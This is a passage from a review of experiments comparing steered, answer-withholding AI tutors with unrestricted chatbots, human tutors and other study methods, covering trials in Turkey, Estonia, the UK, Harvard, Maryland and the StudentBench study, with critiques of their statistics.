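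Repeated coaxing uses up a student's daily limit, but so do honest questions. Students in the chemistry course sent an average of 16 messages per session. If every message counted as a query, a limit of eight would have cut off the average session halfway through. Limiting only requests for solutions would be fairer, but the classifier would have to recognize them.

### Ratings of Estonia's learning app

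Estonia has introduced a steered tutor nationwide through its AI Leap program. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted it from ChatGPT Edu. In *Insights into Estonia's OpenAI rollout* (Busson and Jolie, 2026), the scientist who leads the program's evaluation says the app stops to ask students questions instead of simply giving answers.

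Early ratings of the app are poor. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* introduced a report on the company's work with governments and schools. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean-language summary of that report, 182 respondents gave the app an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5. The second score means that the share of respondents unlikely to recommend the app was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would strongly recommend it.

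These ratings come from a very small share of the app's potential users. The summary gives them alongside a teacher survey, so some or all respondents may have been teachers. It is also unclear whether they disliked the questioning, the app's quality or something else. Students might rate a tutor poorly because it makes them work, as some did with StratL, or because it doesn't help them.

An independent assessment published by AI Leap lists 12 possible risks of the program, including that the app could undermine reliable assessment and honest learning. It doesn't predict that these harms will happen. OpenAI's report has no results on learning yet, and OpenAI warns that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. The company recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto.

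## Experiments comparing more and less steered AI tutors

An experiment that compares a steered tutor with no AI can show whether the tutor is useful, but not whether limiting its help did any good, because students with the tutor also got instant explanations and a new tool to try. If both groups have an AI and only its behavior differs, most of these other influences cancel out, and a difference in scores on a later unassisted test probably comes from the steering.

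### The Turkish high-school trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, made this comparison with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. Each session had three parts:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved examples on the board.
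2. Students worked through practice problems with whatever help their group had.
3. Students took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same concept as one of the practice problems.

Practice and exam both counted toward students' grades. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for all four sessions:

- The control group had the textbook and course notes.
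- The GPT Base group had a chat window running GPT-4. Its system prompt contained the current problem and told the model to tutor the student, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully".
- The GPT Tutor group had the same chat window and the same model, with a much longer prompt that told it to hold back the solution.

The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, so assigning whole classes was close to assigning students individually. The main analysis excludes the honors classes, which the school fills differently, and covers the 839 other students who completed a background survey.

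### What GPT Tutor's prompt contained

Part of the prompt was the same for every problem. It told the model to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and to give more if the student still struggled. The model could explain a mistake and suggest the next step, but never give the full solution. If the student proposed an answer, the model had to tell them whether it was right.

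Teachers at the school wrote the rest. For example, one problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and runs parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers' notes for it included:

- the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it
- an opening question for students who hadn't started, about the slopes of parallel lines
- a likely mistake, which is to read the slope as 2 straight from the equation when it is 2/3, and what to say about it

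This is close to the sample configuration for the binary search assignment, which includes a reference solution and a common error. Someone had to write such notes for each of the 57 practice problems.

### Harm avoided, but no learning gained

The table shows average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, each score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
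|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 (+48%) | 64.5 (+127%) |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 (−17%) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half but lowered later exam scores by 5.4 points, or 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and exam scores were about the same as with a textbook. The margin of error on that exam result is roughly −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so the trial could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

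The trial therefore shows that steering prevented harm, but not that the steered tutor taught students anything extra. Instructors whose students will use a chatbot anyway have good reason to prefer one like GPT Tutor, but these exam scores give no reason to introduce a chatbot into a class in the first place.

The gap between the two AI groups was 5 points on the exam in the main analysis, which adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and other differences. It was 2.8 points in a simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues had registered in advance.

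Practice scores may have risen so much with GPT Tutor partly because it told students whether an answer was right. A student could keep proposing answers until the tutor accepted one, much as Baker's students typed numbers into older tutoring software. By the fourth session, 24% of opening messages to GPT Tutor were attempted answers, more than any other kind. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that students were working on the problems themselves. Many surely were, but the messages alone don't show which answers were honest attempts and which were guesses.

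### Withholding and accuracy changed together

The two chatbots differed in more than whether they gave answers, because only GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Students in the GPT Base group may have done badly on the exam because the chatbot did their work or because it taught them mistakes.

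Bastani and colleagues argue for the first explanation and offer three pieces of evidence:

- When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem. They did not score detectably lower on the matching exam problem, as they should have if they had learned the wrong method.
- Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. Students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the slips, so many were probably copying.
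- In each session, between about half and two-thirds of the opening messages to GPT Base either asked for the answer or just repeated the question.

This is fairly convincing evidence that wrong answers were not the main cause of the harm. But it doesn't include the comparison instructors would most want, between GPT Tutor and a chatbot that has the correct solutions and gives them freely. Current models would get nearly all of these high-school problems right, so most students now have such a chatbot. Copying correct answers might harm learning just as much, or students might learn something from reading a sound solution.

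The teachers' notes on common mistakes are a third difference. An instructor who copied only the ban on full solutions would not be using the tutor that the trial tested.

### What students believed they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used GPT Base scored lower than the control group but gave themselves similar ratings on both questions. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored the same as the control group but rated their performance higher and found the practice more useful. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

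Student surveys like CodeHelp's are therefore a poor way to find out whether a tutor works.

The trial also tested only one early design. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering." Later tutors may do better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* reports higher exam scores, but only in comparison with classes that didn't have the AI. The Turkish exams also came right after practice, so it is unclear how long the harm lasted.

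### Questions compared with explanations

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) avoid part of the accuracy problem in *Turning Errors into Successes*, because every group in their experiment received the correct answer or worked with a tutor that had it. They recruited 400 adults online who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river. Participants then practiced on three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

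Participants had to attempt each problem before getting any help. They then received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a prewritten explanation and a diagram
- the same explanation plus, after an error, a few sentences from a language model about that particular error
- a conversation with a Socratic tutor, which had the equation and the explanation but withheld the answer and asked guiding questions

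The third and fourth groups give the cleanest comparison because both used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model explained the error in one group and helped the participant correct it in the other.

On test questions that matched the practice, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the groups that got explanations, but it showed no gain on questions that went beyond the practice. Participants in the Socratic group resolved 64% of their errors during the conversations and found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the other participants did. Explanations tailored to the participant's error were no better than generic ones, and neither kind was reliably better than just showing the correct equation.

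Asher and colleagues had predicted in writing that the Socratic tutor would bring no benefit over explanations, so they are unlikely to have designed the study to favor it. But its sessions took nearly twice as long, and the experiment doesn't show how people who got explanations would have done if they had spent that extra time on more problems. Asher and colleagues think the tutor works through the additional practice, because each guiding question is another small attempt with feedback. If they are right, withholding the answer helps mainly by allowing those attempts, and a tutor that withholds it without getting the student to try again would lose the benefit.

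The setting also favored the tutor more than homework does. The tutor responded after each attempt without being asked, whereas most chatbots wait for a question. Participants were paid, and they took the test right after practice.

### Two chatbots that both refuse to write the essay

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether elaborate questioning adds anything once a tutor already withholds answers. Sixty-five students at four Swiss secondary schools each wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with one of two randomly assigned chatbots.

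Both chatbots ran on the same small language model, in the same interface, with instructions not to supply answers or essay text. The control chatbot had a single tutoring prompt. The other, MAIKE, had a structured Socratic design:

1. It analyzed the essay for weak arguments and wrote eight critical questions about them.
2. It picked one question and discussed it with the student, keeping notes on what the student seemed to understand.
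3. It helped the student plan a revision, which the student then wrote.
4. When the student submitted a new version, it compared the two and started again.

In the researchers' constructed example, a student claims that a right answer means we have learned. After a question from MAIKE about how a right answer shows learning, the student works out the difference between copying an answer and understanding it.

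Students using MAIKE discussed the ideas in their essays in 56% of their classified messages, compared with 44% in the control group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Students using MAIKE also more often went back to the discussion after an edit instead of ending the round.

The essays improved about equally in both groups. Two teachers scored the drafts without knowing which chatbot each student had used, and 12 of 30 MAIKE students (40%) and 13 of 32 control students (41%) did better on the final draft. Three control students and no MAIKE students did worse. On the logic of the argument alone, more control students improved (34% against 17%). These counts exclude three students who barely did the task.

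With groups this small, the true difference in the share who improved could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The scoring was also shaky. The researchers dropped two of the teachers' five criteria because agreement on them was no better than chance. More importantly, students revised their essays with the chatbot available and never wrote one without it, so the experiment measures the quality of assisted work and provides little evidence about learning.

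The study gives developers little reason to build the more complicated design. MAIKE typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the control chatbot. Favero and colleagues found that MAIKE students who more often made a substantive edit after discussing ideas tended to improve more, a pattern they didn't find among control students. But they looked at 13 such measures in a small sample, so this is mainly an idea to test in a later experiment.

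### Other head-to-head trials

There is little controlled evidence on steering AI tutors. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence about students or teachers. None of the 20 involved students in US schools, and many involved adults or a single short session. Fesler and colleagues consider tools with limits designed for teaching more promising than general-purpose chatbots. The collection ends in October 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 trials.

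*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) brings together six experiments that gave learners the same kind of AI and randomly varied the steering. They are the Turkish trial, one by Gallegos, and four by teams led by Bassner, Franco, Hou and Kreijkes. The table shows how much better the more steered group did on a later test. For Bassner and Franco, each figure comes from subtracting one AI group's result from the other's.

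| Experiment | What the steered group had | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani | A tutor with solutions and a ban on revealing them | +0.18 |
| Bassner | A tutor that gave structured help, instead of ChatGPT | −0.06 |
| Hou | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Gallegos | Written guidance on using the AI | +0.22 |
| Franco | Written guidance on using the AI | −0.16 |
| Kreijkes | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |

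Contractor and Reyes count four successes and two exceptions. That count is less encouraging for someone building a steered tutor, because only the first two experiments changed the tutor. The other four changed what students did with an AI, through guidance, prompts or notes. The largest effect, from Hou's team, is very imprecise because the study divided 95 undergraduates among three groups.

Bassner's team gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise with a scaffolded tutor, ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned detectably more or less. ChatGPT therefore caused no detectable harm to learning that the steered tutor could have prevented. This fits the Turkish result reasonably well if steering helps mainly by stopping a chatbot from replacing practice.

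Franco's team taught some Esperanto to students at the University of Nottingham. Written advice on learning with ChatGPT made students paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Getting students to stop asking for answers may not be enough if they don't do something useful instead.

### When unrestricted access helped

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which an unrestricted chatbot improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI they liked, and the rest only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a test without help, and an unannounced second test about a week later.

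Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD), or about a third of a question out of five, and 3.9 points higher on the second (0.21 SD). Cheating may explain part of the first gain, since students who had been allowed AI admitted breaking the test's rules more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but that gain is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.07). Students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it a week later, though this result is similarly uncertain.

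Most students used the chatbot a little like a tutor, although nobody had told it to act like one. The chat logs show that 56% of the students with access asked it to explain concepts and 29% had it draft text. Students who used it only for explanations or feedback were still 0.24 SD ahead of the control group a week later. Those who used it only to write for them submitted much better essays in the first session but scored 0.24 SD below the control group on the test a week later. This last result is very weak evidence because the group had only about six students.

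### Less persistence and weaker skills

Other 2026 studies of unrestricted AI suggest the opposite. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems either alone with a panel of tips or with access to ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints, answers or full solutions. On later problems without ChatGPT, the people who had used it gave up sooner and did worse. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for direct answers. Only 27% had asked for hints, and Contractor and Reyes report that this group scored 0.29 SD higher on the unaided problems than those who asked for answers.

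Contractor and Reyes describe similar results elsewhere. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a test they took without it. Those who asked the AI to explain its code did better than developers who had it do the work.

The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 3.2 million records of students' ordinary homework over ten years in ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph, which are much harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The time fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable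 change in fifth grade.

Students also got faster at word problems on unsupervised placement tests but not on supervised ones, which is hard to explain by better teaching or clearer software. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have answered 60% of word problems correctly, that is a drop to about 53%.

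This evidence is observational, and Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe whether any particular student used AI. The estimate for test answers is also imprecise, since the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. But one would expect this pattern if students were pasting homework into chatbots, and students with a steered tutor can do that too.

### What separates the cases

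The studies differ most obviously in what students asked for. Turkish students mostly asked GPT Base for answers and did worse later, while Middlebury students mostly asked for explanations and did better. The fraction and programming studies show the same pattern among people using a single tool. But people choose what to ask, and those who ask for hints may already be more interested or more able. Only experiments that randomly assign the steering can rule this out, and their results are mixed.

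What students have to produce probably matters too. Mathematics exams test whether students can solve problems, so a chatbot that solves the practice problems removes the practice. At Middlebury, the later tests covered facts and mechanisms, which a chatbot can explain without doing the student's learning. Explaining to our binary search student what `hi` stands for is like the Middlebury case, while correcting the student's loop is like the Turkish one.

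Time spent working may explain as much as either. The Middlebury students had a fixed 35 minutes and couldn't leave early, so those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Students who save time on homework can stop early. In a study by Strömberg and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes describe, Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse on exams, but the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well.

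The effect of motivation is harder to judge. The Middlebury students had volunteered for a study on learning, and each correct test answer earned them a lottery ticket. The people solving fractions were told that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they got right, so they had less reason to avoid asking for answers. These two studies fit the idea that unrestricted chatbots are safer for voluntary study than for assigned practice. The Turkish study fits it less well, because the exams counted toward students' grades and those with GPT Base still asked for answers and did worse. They also didn't realize that they had learned less, so a stronger incentive might not have changed how they used it.

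## Short trials against other ways of studying

Several trials have compared a steered tutor with a class, a web search, a written hint or a human tutor. Each tests the tutor as a whole, so none can isolate the effect of withholding solutions. Contractor and Reyes found at Middlebury that even students with an unrestricted chatbot can do better than a group without AI.

### A physics lesson at home or in class

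In fall 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a GPT-based tutor in Kestin's introductory physics course at Harvard University. The 194 students had two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. A randomly chosen group learned the first topic from the tutor in their rooms while the others went to class, and the groups swapped for the second topic. The class was a strong comparison because Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems together and get explanations after they have struggled.

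Students took a short test right before and right after each lesson. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they averaged 4.4 after a lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after a class, and gained about twice as much with the tutor. This implies a starting score of about 2.8, and gains of roughly 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), a blog post by an economics lecturer, gives the difference as 0.63 SD after adjusting for students' earlier scores. A rough calculation from the number of students puts the margin of error at about ±0.2 SD, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, and a journal published the study in 2025.

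The tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to keep its messages to a few sentences. According to The Hechinger Report, it was supposed to encourage students to try a step before revealing the answer, give away only one step at a time and never put the full solution in a single message. These rules delay the solution but don't withhold it. They would do little to keep the answer from our binary search student, because changing `<` to `<=` is only one step.

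Both versions of the lesson used the same activities, and the tutor worked from the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for class. But students with the tutor worked alone, set their own pace and got personal feedback. The researchers think the pace and the feedback helped. Students spent less time with the tutor than in class, so extra study time doesn't explain the result.

The students were also learning a new topic, so they had less reason to demand answers than students with homework due that night. The researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show how many students would use the tutor on their own. Kestin has also tried the tutor with homework and told the Hechinger Report that it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

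Research in mathematics gives some reason for caution about replacing classes with an AI tutor. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis, updated every two months, of 37 studies that compared learning mathematics with and without generative AI. In the November 2026 version, the estimated benefit was 0.68 standard deviations (SD) when AI supplemented a teacher but only 0.09 SD when it replaced one. The second estimate comes from just four studies, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.52 SD.

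### Study mode against a web search

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which works through added instructions. More than 300 college students prepared for microeconomics and neuroscience exams. OpenAI randomly assigned them to one of two versions of study mode or to a control group that used ordinary online sources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Sessions nominally lasted 40 minutes.

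In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, they scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI says technical problems reduced some students' study time.

OpenAI published no margins of error with these results and said it was still analyzing the data. The 15% is a relative difference, so it would turn a score of 60 into 69, and it can't be converted into standard deviations without the spread of scores. Each version of study mode beat the control group in microeconomics, but both comparisons used the same control students, so the two results aren't independent.

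The results include everyone who had access to study mode, even students who barely used it. That makes them useful to a university deciding whether to offer the tool, but they probably understate its effect on students who use it fully.

The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's questions and hints improved on the standard product. In the Middlebury experiment, which had similarly long sessions, students with access to ordinary AI scored about 13% higher on the immediate test than those without it. The two trials used different topics and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. But given the Middlebury result, a 15% gain over web search doesn't suggest that study mode did better than ordinary ChatGPT would have. OpenAI could test this by adding a fourth group that uses ordinary ChatGPT.

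### A model, a human tutor or a written hint

A human tutor is a harder comparison, because human tutors also respond to individual mistakes and can hold back answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi, reports a seven-week trial that made this comparison in five UK secondary schools. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's mathematics platform in class for an hour a week.

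Each short unit on the platform consists of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first one wrong, the software offered help:

- The 91 students in the control group received a prewritten hint about their particular mistake.
- The other 74 entered a text chat. The software randomly connected each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, Google's model trained for teaching. In LearnLM chats, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced every message before the student saw it.

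The two kinds of chat looked identical to students, so students' attitudes toward AI are unlikely to explain any difference between the chats. The table shows estimated success rates after each kind of help, with 95% intervals for the last row.

| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
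| First question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The top row is weak evidence of learning, because students had just discussed that very question in the chats. The bottom row is more informative because each unit builds on the one before, so students had to apply what they had learned to a new topic without help. Students who had worked with LearnLM did nearly as well on this question as those who hadn't needed help with the previous unit, who got it right 69.0% of the time.

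The intervals for LearnLM and human tutors overlap, but they could do so even if there were a real difference, so the interval for the difference is a better guide. LearnLM did an estimated 5.5 percentage points better, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so human tutors may have been just as good or slightly better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM did better at 93.6%, but calling this a "clear advantage" is too strong. The interval may also be too narrow, because the comparison uses about 700 chats from only 74 students and the analysis seems to treat chats with the same student as independent after adjusting for earlier performance.

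LearnLM's lead over written hints was larger, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4), but this comparison wasn't fully random. Students who canceled a chat before the tutor's first message got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. If impatient or less motivated students canceled more often, they would have lowered that group's score.

### Questions that outlasted students' patience

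The human tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. Pacing was their most common reason for editing a draft, accounting for 44.3% of edits, or about one in nine of all drafts.

Students had often already found the right answer when LearnLM prompted them to explain why it was right. One tutor described the typical student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem, and one said frustrated students often lost all interest in the question.

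LearnLM's question was reasonable because a student choosing among four options may have guessed. Our binary search student could also find `<=` by trial and error. But one such question may be enough, and a student who explains the answer correctly should be able to move on.

The results therefore describe LearnLM after experienced teachers had removed many of its least welcome questions. Without the teachers, more students might have given up. But some tutors said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. One had previously focused on identifying the misconception herself, whereas LearnLM asked students how they had reached their answer. If tutors copied this approach in their own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

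### AI tutors without a supervisor

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, compared human tutors with AI tutors that nobody supervised. They recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, and paid them $50 to study for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each session covered either mathematics or verbal reasoning:

1. The student took a 27-question test and spent about five minutes reviewing mistakes.
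2. For the next hour, the student worked with one of 13 AI tutors, worked with a human tutor by video call, or watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE.
3. The student took a second test with new questions on the same concepts.

The students who watched videos improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and had more practice with the test. Students tutored by AI improved by 6.2 points more than the video group (4.1 to 8.2), or about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting scores, and those tutored by humans improved by 7.0 points more (3.9 to 10.2).

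Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. Their equivalence test checked whether the whole interval for the difference fell within 4.1 points in either direction, a margin set in advance within which they would ignore a difference. The AI tutors did 0.6 points worse than the human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.2 to +1.0, so they passed. But the margin was generous, at about two-thirds of the total gain from AI tutoring.

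The result also varied by subject. AI tutors did 0.9 points better than human tutors in mathematics (−1.8 to 3.6) and 2.2 points worse in verbal reasoning (−4.3 to −0.1), where they didn't pass the equivalence test. The human group was small, with 140 sessions and nine tutors per subject. Without adjusting for starting scores, one check didn't establish equivalence in either subject.

Even rough equivalence would matter because AI tutors cost much less. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest one to pass its own equivalence test, cost about 7 cents per session, while an hour with a human tutor typically costs $75.

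A more serious gap, which Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge, is that no group spent the hour practicing GRE problems alone. In mathematics, students who got ten more practice problems right gained 5.6 points more, after adjustment for their starting scores. That difference is nearly as large as the whole benefit of AI tutoring, though students who solve more problems may differ in other ways. Asher and colleagues likewise suspect that their Socratic tutor worked mainly by getting people to practice more. If so, a workbook with an answer key might produce much of the same gain.

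### How far the GRE tutors withheld answers

The AI tutors in StudentBench had only light steering. Their prompt included instructions to teach the concept and "not to hand over answers", but it also allowed direct explanation in a short lesson and didn't forbid worked solutions. Northcutt and colleagues left out more detailed guidance, such as asking for an attempt before giving hints, because they wanted to test the models more than their own prompt writing. The surrounding software still invited students to try a problem first and, after a wrong answer, prompted the tutor to help them find the mistake.

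The tutors often wrote out solutions anyway. The researchers used an automatic rule to flag sessions in which the tutor sent a student at least one reply of 140 words or more that contained the language of a solution or calculation. The rule flagged 41% of sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96% of those with Claude Opus 5.

Across the 12 tutors that the study compared in both subjects, how often a tutor did this was almost unrelated to how much its students gained. The rule is crude because it can't distinguish an explanation after a serious attempt from an answer given on demand. The study also found no statistically significant differences in learning among these tutors, so there may have been little variation to explain.

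Northcutt and colleagues also tried more detailed prompts that included the missing guidance. In an early mathematics pilot, students gained 14.3 points with the short prompts and 8.9 with the detailed ones. With two other models, later groups did better with the detailed prompts, by 3.6 and 4.6 points after adjustment. None of these differences was statistically significant. The detailed prompts also changed much more than how much the tutor withheld, and the later groups took part at different times, so it is unclear whether stricter tutors would have taught more or less.

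The mathematics studies that Strohmaier and colleagues combine give no sign that customizing an AI tutor increases its advantage over learning without AI. The average benefit was 0.51 SD in studies that had modified the AI to improve its mathematics or teaching and 0.54 SD in those that hadn't. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because "modified" covers much more than withholding answers and the studies differed in many other ways.

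### Immediate scores, new topics and delayed recall

The four trials also tested different things.

| Trial | What the test covered | When students took it |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | The lesson they had just had | Right after the lesson |
| LearnLM in UK schools | The next topic in the sequence | The same day |
| Study mode | The subject they had studied | After the study session |
| StudentBench | New questions on the same concepts | Right after the hour of tutoring |

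A test right after a lesson partly measures what students remember from a few minutes earlier. The LearnLM trial tested students on a new topic, which is harder, but counted only those who reached that topic on the same day. It also used one question per unit, whereas StudentBench used a full-length test section.

None of the four trials reports what students remembered days or weeks later, which is what most instructors care about. Even a real gain can shrink quickly, as the gain at Middlebury seems to have done within about a week.

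Delayed tests are rare in this field. Of the 74 effects that Strohmaier and colleagues collected, 71 came from immediate tests. The three delayed effects averaged 0.72 SD, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 SD, so they are weak evidence of how much students forget.

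## Trials that last a whole course

In the short trials, researchers set aside time for studying, and students had little else to do during it. Over a term, most students decide for themselves whether to open the tutor. The novelty wears off, and time with the tutor can replace time in class, on the course forum or in office hours. Few studies last long enough to show these effects. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of ChatGPT in education in which 31 of the 44 studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less.

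### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland developed the Virtual Study Assistant, a chatbot in each course's website for materials, assignments and discussion. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it before the university offered it to all 40,000 students. The trial ran in fall 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

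The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly chose 15 of them to get the assistant. Those instructors' students could use it as much or as little as they liked. The other 15 instructors taught as usual.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o and looked up passages in course materials that the instructor had selected. It answered questions directly by default and guided students toward the answer in tutor mode. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, a critique by an education professor (Bartanen, 2026), quotes the paper's statement that only two instructors ended the term in tutor mode. So for most students, the assistant had no instruction to withhold anything. It was closer to an unrestricted chatbot with access to the course files than to a steered tutor, and Liu and colleagues accept that their findings don't establish what a more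 scaffolded tutor would do.

The table shows the estimated effects of access, in SD.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | −0.29 (p < 0.10) |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 | Similar |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 | Similar |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 | Similar |

If course grades have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, a loss of 0.37 SD would lower an average grade of 80 to about 76. Homework scores did not improve either, and some estimates were negative. First-generation students, whose parents did not complete college, had an estimated grade loss more than twice that of other students.

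According to figures Bartanen quotes from the paper, about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

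### Thirty instructors

The grade estimates are less precise than they look from the number of students, because the researchers assigned instructors, rather than individual students, to the two groups. Any other difference between the instructors in each group, such as how strictly they graded, affected whole sections at once.

If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, the margin of error with 15 instructors on each side would be about ±0.24 SD, compared with ±0.08 if the researchers had assigned the 2,379 students individually. Matching instructors by course should narrow the ±0.24 somewhat. But the same-course comparison, which gives the clearest result, leaves out some of the 30 instructors, which widens its margin again. For all courses together, a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 SD to slightly above zero.

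The number of instructors may also have changed during the study. The recruitment notice, University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, required at least two instructors of a course to consent before the random assignment. A conference description, EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, gives the study's size as over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger figures may count volunteers. But if instructors dropped out after the assignment, the remaining groups might not have been comparable.

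Bartanen's main objection is that a tool most students ignored should have had almost no average effect, and he calls many of the paper's main claims "at best, unsupported". The arithmetic supports his objection. If only the 15% who used the assistant were worse off, a 0.29 SD drop across everyone would require a loss of about 1.9 SD per user, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. It is very hard to believe that a session or two with a chatbot caused such a large drop.

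The effect could be real only if giving an instructor the assistant affected students who never opened it. Bartanen quotes the researchers as pointing to the broader AI environment at the university. An official chatbot may have made students more comfortable using ChatGPT for coursework, or instructors may have offered less help because they expected the assistant to provide it. Chance differences between instructors seem at least as likely as either explanation.

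The same problem affects the drop in participation. Participation includes quizzes, assignment submissions and discussion posts, so an instructor who sets fewer online quizzes lowers it for the entire section, whether or not anyone opens the assistant.

The closest thing to a reply is the University of Maryland's page *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, though it does not mention Bartanen. The page reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. The university advises instructors to treat the assistant as a supplement to course materials, office hours and contact with other students. This advice is sensible, but if students who never used the assistant also lost ground, its answers can't be the main reason for the losses.

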